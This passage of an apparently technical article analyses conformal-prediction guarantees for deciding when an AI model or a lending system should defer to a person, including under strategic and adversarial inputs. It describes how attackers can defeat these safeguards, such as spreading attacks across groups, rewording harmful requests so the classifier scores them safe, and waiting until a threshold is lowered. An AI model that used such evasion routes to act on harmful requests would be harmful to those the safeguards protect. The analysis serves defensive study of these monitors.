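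The group guarantee helps if the operator can describe the attacks beforehand. Suppose all 50 attacks, and no other inputs, come from accounts less than a day old. If new accounts form a group, 90% coverage would allow about five missed attacks, plus a margin that can be large for such a small group. But an attacker who knows the groups can spread the attacks across them. If the 1,000 inputs fall into ten groups of 100, with five attacks in each, 90% coverage allows ten misses per group, so the system could still miss all 50 attacks. The same is true of thresholds if the attacks are spread evenly across them.

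Harmful requests are the group that matters, but the assistant can't tell which requests are harmful before deciding. An operator could keep a separate threshold for the label "harmful" and adjust it only after a request turns out to be harmful. By the same argument, this limits misses among harmful requests alone. With α = 10%, η = 0.5 and 50 harmful requests, the assistant would miss at most eight.

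That protection could require the assistant to defer almost every request. Suppose attackers can word requests so that the classifier gives "harmful" a probability near zero, and so a nonconformity score near 1. If the threshold starts at 0.85, the first miss raises it to 1.30, and every set then contains "harmful". The assistant would defer every request until seven more harmful ones had brought the threshold back below 1.

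If the assistant acts on a harmful request and nobody notices, the operator may mislabel the request as safe. The update then counts the mistake as a correct decision and lowers the threshold, so each such error makes the assistant slightly more likely to act alone.

### Calibrating for people who respond to the rule

Many people who change their inputs aren't trying to cause harm. A loan applicant who knows the bank's rule may pay off a credit card before applying. Economists model such people as weighing the gain from a better decision against the money or effort the change takes. This trade-off can replace distance as the limit on how much people change their inputs.

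Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, start with a set of possible responses. Each response turns a person's original features x into altered ones and leaves the true label unchanged. One kind of response picks the x′ with the highest value of

u(x′) − cost(x, x′)/λ,

where u is the gain and λ runs from 0, for no effort, to 1, for a fully rational response. Another tries several random changes, keeps the best and repeats this up to a set number of times. In both, people try to keep an unwanted label, such as "spam", out of the prediction set.

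The defender then calibrates on the worst response for each example, as Carlevaro and colleagues do with their list of known attacks. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set for a new person contains the true label under every assumed response.

Csillag and colleagues tested two classifiers, an ordinary one and one they had repeatedly retrained on altered messages. The test used a collection of emails and a 90% coverage target, and spammers tried to keep the label "spam" out of the prediction set.

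| Classifier | Response | Coverage, ordinary calibration | Coverage, strategic calibration | Extra labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | gain minus cost | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Ordinary | random search | 29% | 87% | 0.77 |
| Retrained | gain minus cost | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Retrained | random search | 46% | 89% | 0.53 |

There are only two labels, so an increase of 1.06 in average set size is very large. If the ordinary sets held about one label on average, the new ones must nearly always have held both, and a filter that acted only on single-label sets would have deferred almost every message. Retraining the classifier reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it.

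Csillag and colleagues also used data about students at risk of dropping out to test what happens when people try harder than the defender assumed. Coverage held when students made less effort than assumed but generally fell below the target when they made more, unless the calibration already allowed for so much effort that further searching changed little.

Their theory also covers wrong assumptions about how people respond, but it gives weak protection against a deliberate attacker. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the true response and the closest assumed one, averaged over people. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If both responses are deterministic and differ even slightly, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise modelling responses as partly random,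 which helps if people do behave randomly. But an attacker who always makes the single best change is still at distance 1 from a model that spreads probability over a continuous range.

The guarantee also averages over people from the calibration population, so, like ProxC's, it does not cover an attacker who picks the starting input.

### Lowering a threshold in steps

Csillag and colleagues need a description of each response, whereas *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the population reacts smoothly. This means that when the operator changes the threshold λ, people's responses change the average loss under any fixed rule by at most γ times the change in λ. "Performative" refers to predictions that change what they predict.

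The operator starts at a threshold so strict that the system accepts nothing by itself. At each step, the operator collects n examples under the current threshold and moves to the lowest λ for which

measured loss at λ + sampling allowance + τ · (current threshold − λ) ≤ α.

The last term guards against the reaction to the change in threshold. Suppose the current threshold is 0.90, α is 10%, the sampling allowance is 2 points and τ is 0.5. Moving to 0.85 requires a guard of 2.5 points, so the operator can move only if the measured loss at 0.85 is at most 5.5%. If τ is at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true loss stays at or below α at every threshold used along the way.

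By the same inequality, if the operator chooses τ too low, the loss can exceed α by up to (γ − τ) times the step size. With γ = 2, τ = 1.4 and a step of 0.1, the excess is at most 6 percentage points. Small steps therefore limit the excess, if the reaction is smooth.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data in a simulation. The bank automatically approved applicants with a low predicted risk of default and sent the others to a person. Any applicant who could qualify by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. The true γ was at most 1.38, and the loss stayed below its limit whenever τ was at least γ, as well as at some lower values, including 0.5. The limit was lenient, since it allowed up to 30% of all applications to be automatic approvals of people who would default. Half of the applicants in the data defaulted, so the bank could have approved 60% of the defaulters.

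### Coverage once the feedback settles

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage after the operator has retrained so often that the model and the population's behaviour no longer change each other. They measure feedback by L, an upper bound on how far the distribution of inputs and labels can move, in total variation distance, when the predictor moves by one unit.

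If L is below 1, the operator can retrain repeatedly, fix the final model and calibrate it on fresh data collected while that model is in use. Coverage at equilibrium is then at least 1 − α − Lε, where ε is the model's remaining distance from equilibrium. But feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the share of defaults is 0.05 + 0.9θ when the bank predicts a share θ. The prediction settles where it equals the actual share, at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 50%. If the 0.05 is replaced by 0.06, the prediction settles at 60%, so an error of one percentage point in the data becomes an error of ten points at equilibrium.

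The operator therefore needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data to reach the same accuracy as without feedback, which is four times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. In one simulation, the required sample size, estimated from a curve fitted to the results, was about 200 for L = 0 and 1,300 for L = 0.7.

If L is 1 or more, no method, however much data it has, can guarantee coverage for every population without sometimes returning sets that contain every label. This is a worst-case result, and some populations with a high L may still be manageable. The critical value also depends on the units, because doubling every distance between predictors would halve L without changing the problem.

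Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the method with simulated manipulation on the same kind of credit data that Li and colleagues used. With ordinary calibration on old data, coverage fell well below the 90% target as the manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90%, but the prediction intervals were wider.

They estimate L for strategic applicants from the cost of changing their features. If moving a distance z costs c · z², the best distance to move is proportional to 1/c, so a small c means a high L. This estimate requires features that vary smoothly across the population, because if everyone had identical features, even a tiny move would count as a complete change in the distribution. For the assistant, rewording a request takes almost no effort, so L could easily be too high for the guarantee.

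### Self-interest and intent to harm

The strategic models suit people who want a favourable decision and must spend effort or money to get it. A student has to work to improve their grades, and an applicant needs money to repay a debt. Such people stop when going further isn't worth the effort or money, so a defender who estimates how much is required can predict roughly how far they will go.

Someone who wants the assistant to carry out a harmful request is self-interested in this sense too, but little deters them from rewording it. If the set of assumed responses includes every wording that keeps the same purpose, the worst nonconformity score for most harmful calibration requests may be close to 1. If the operator applies strategic calibration to harmful requests separately, it would then put both labels in nearly every prediction set. It could work better against spammers who must include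 a working link or a phone number, because they can't remove those by rewording the message.

Attackers can also choose when to act, whereas in the models of Li and colleagues and of Mahrous and Di Pietro, people's behaviour depends only on the rule now in use. That is plausible for loan applicants, who lose by waiting. But a group planning a fraud can behave normally while the bank lowers its threshold, so that every measured loss looks acceptable, and attack once the threshold is low. Neither model allows for a sudden rise in losses while the rule stays the same. The bank could keep measuring losses and tighten the threshold again, but it would learn of the fraud only after the loans had gone unpaid.
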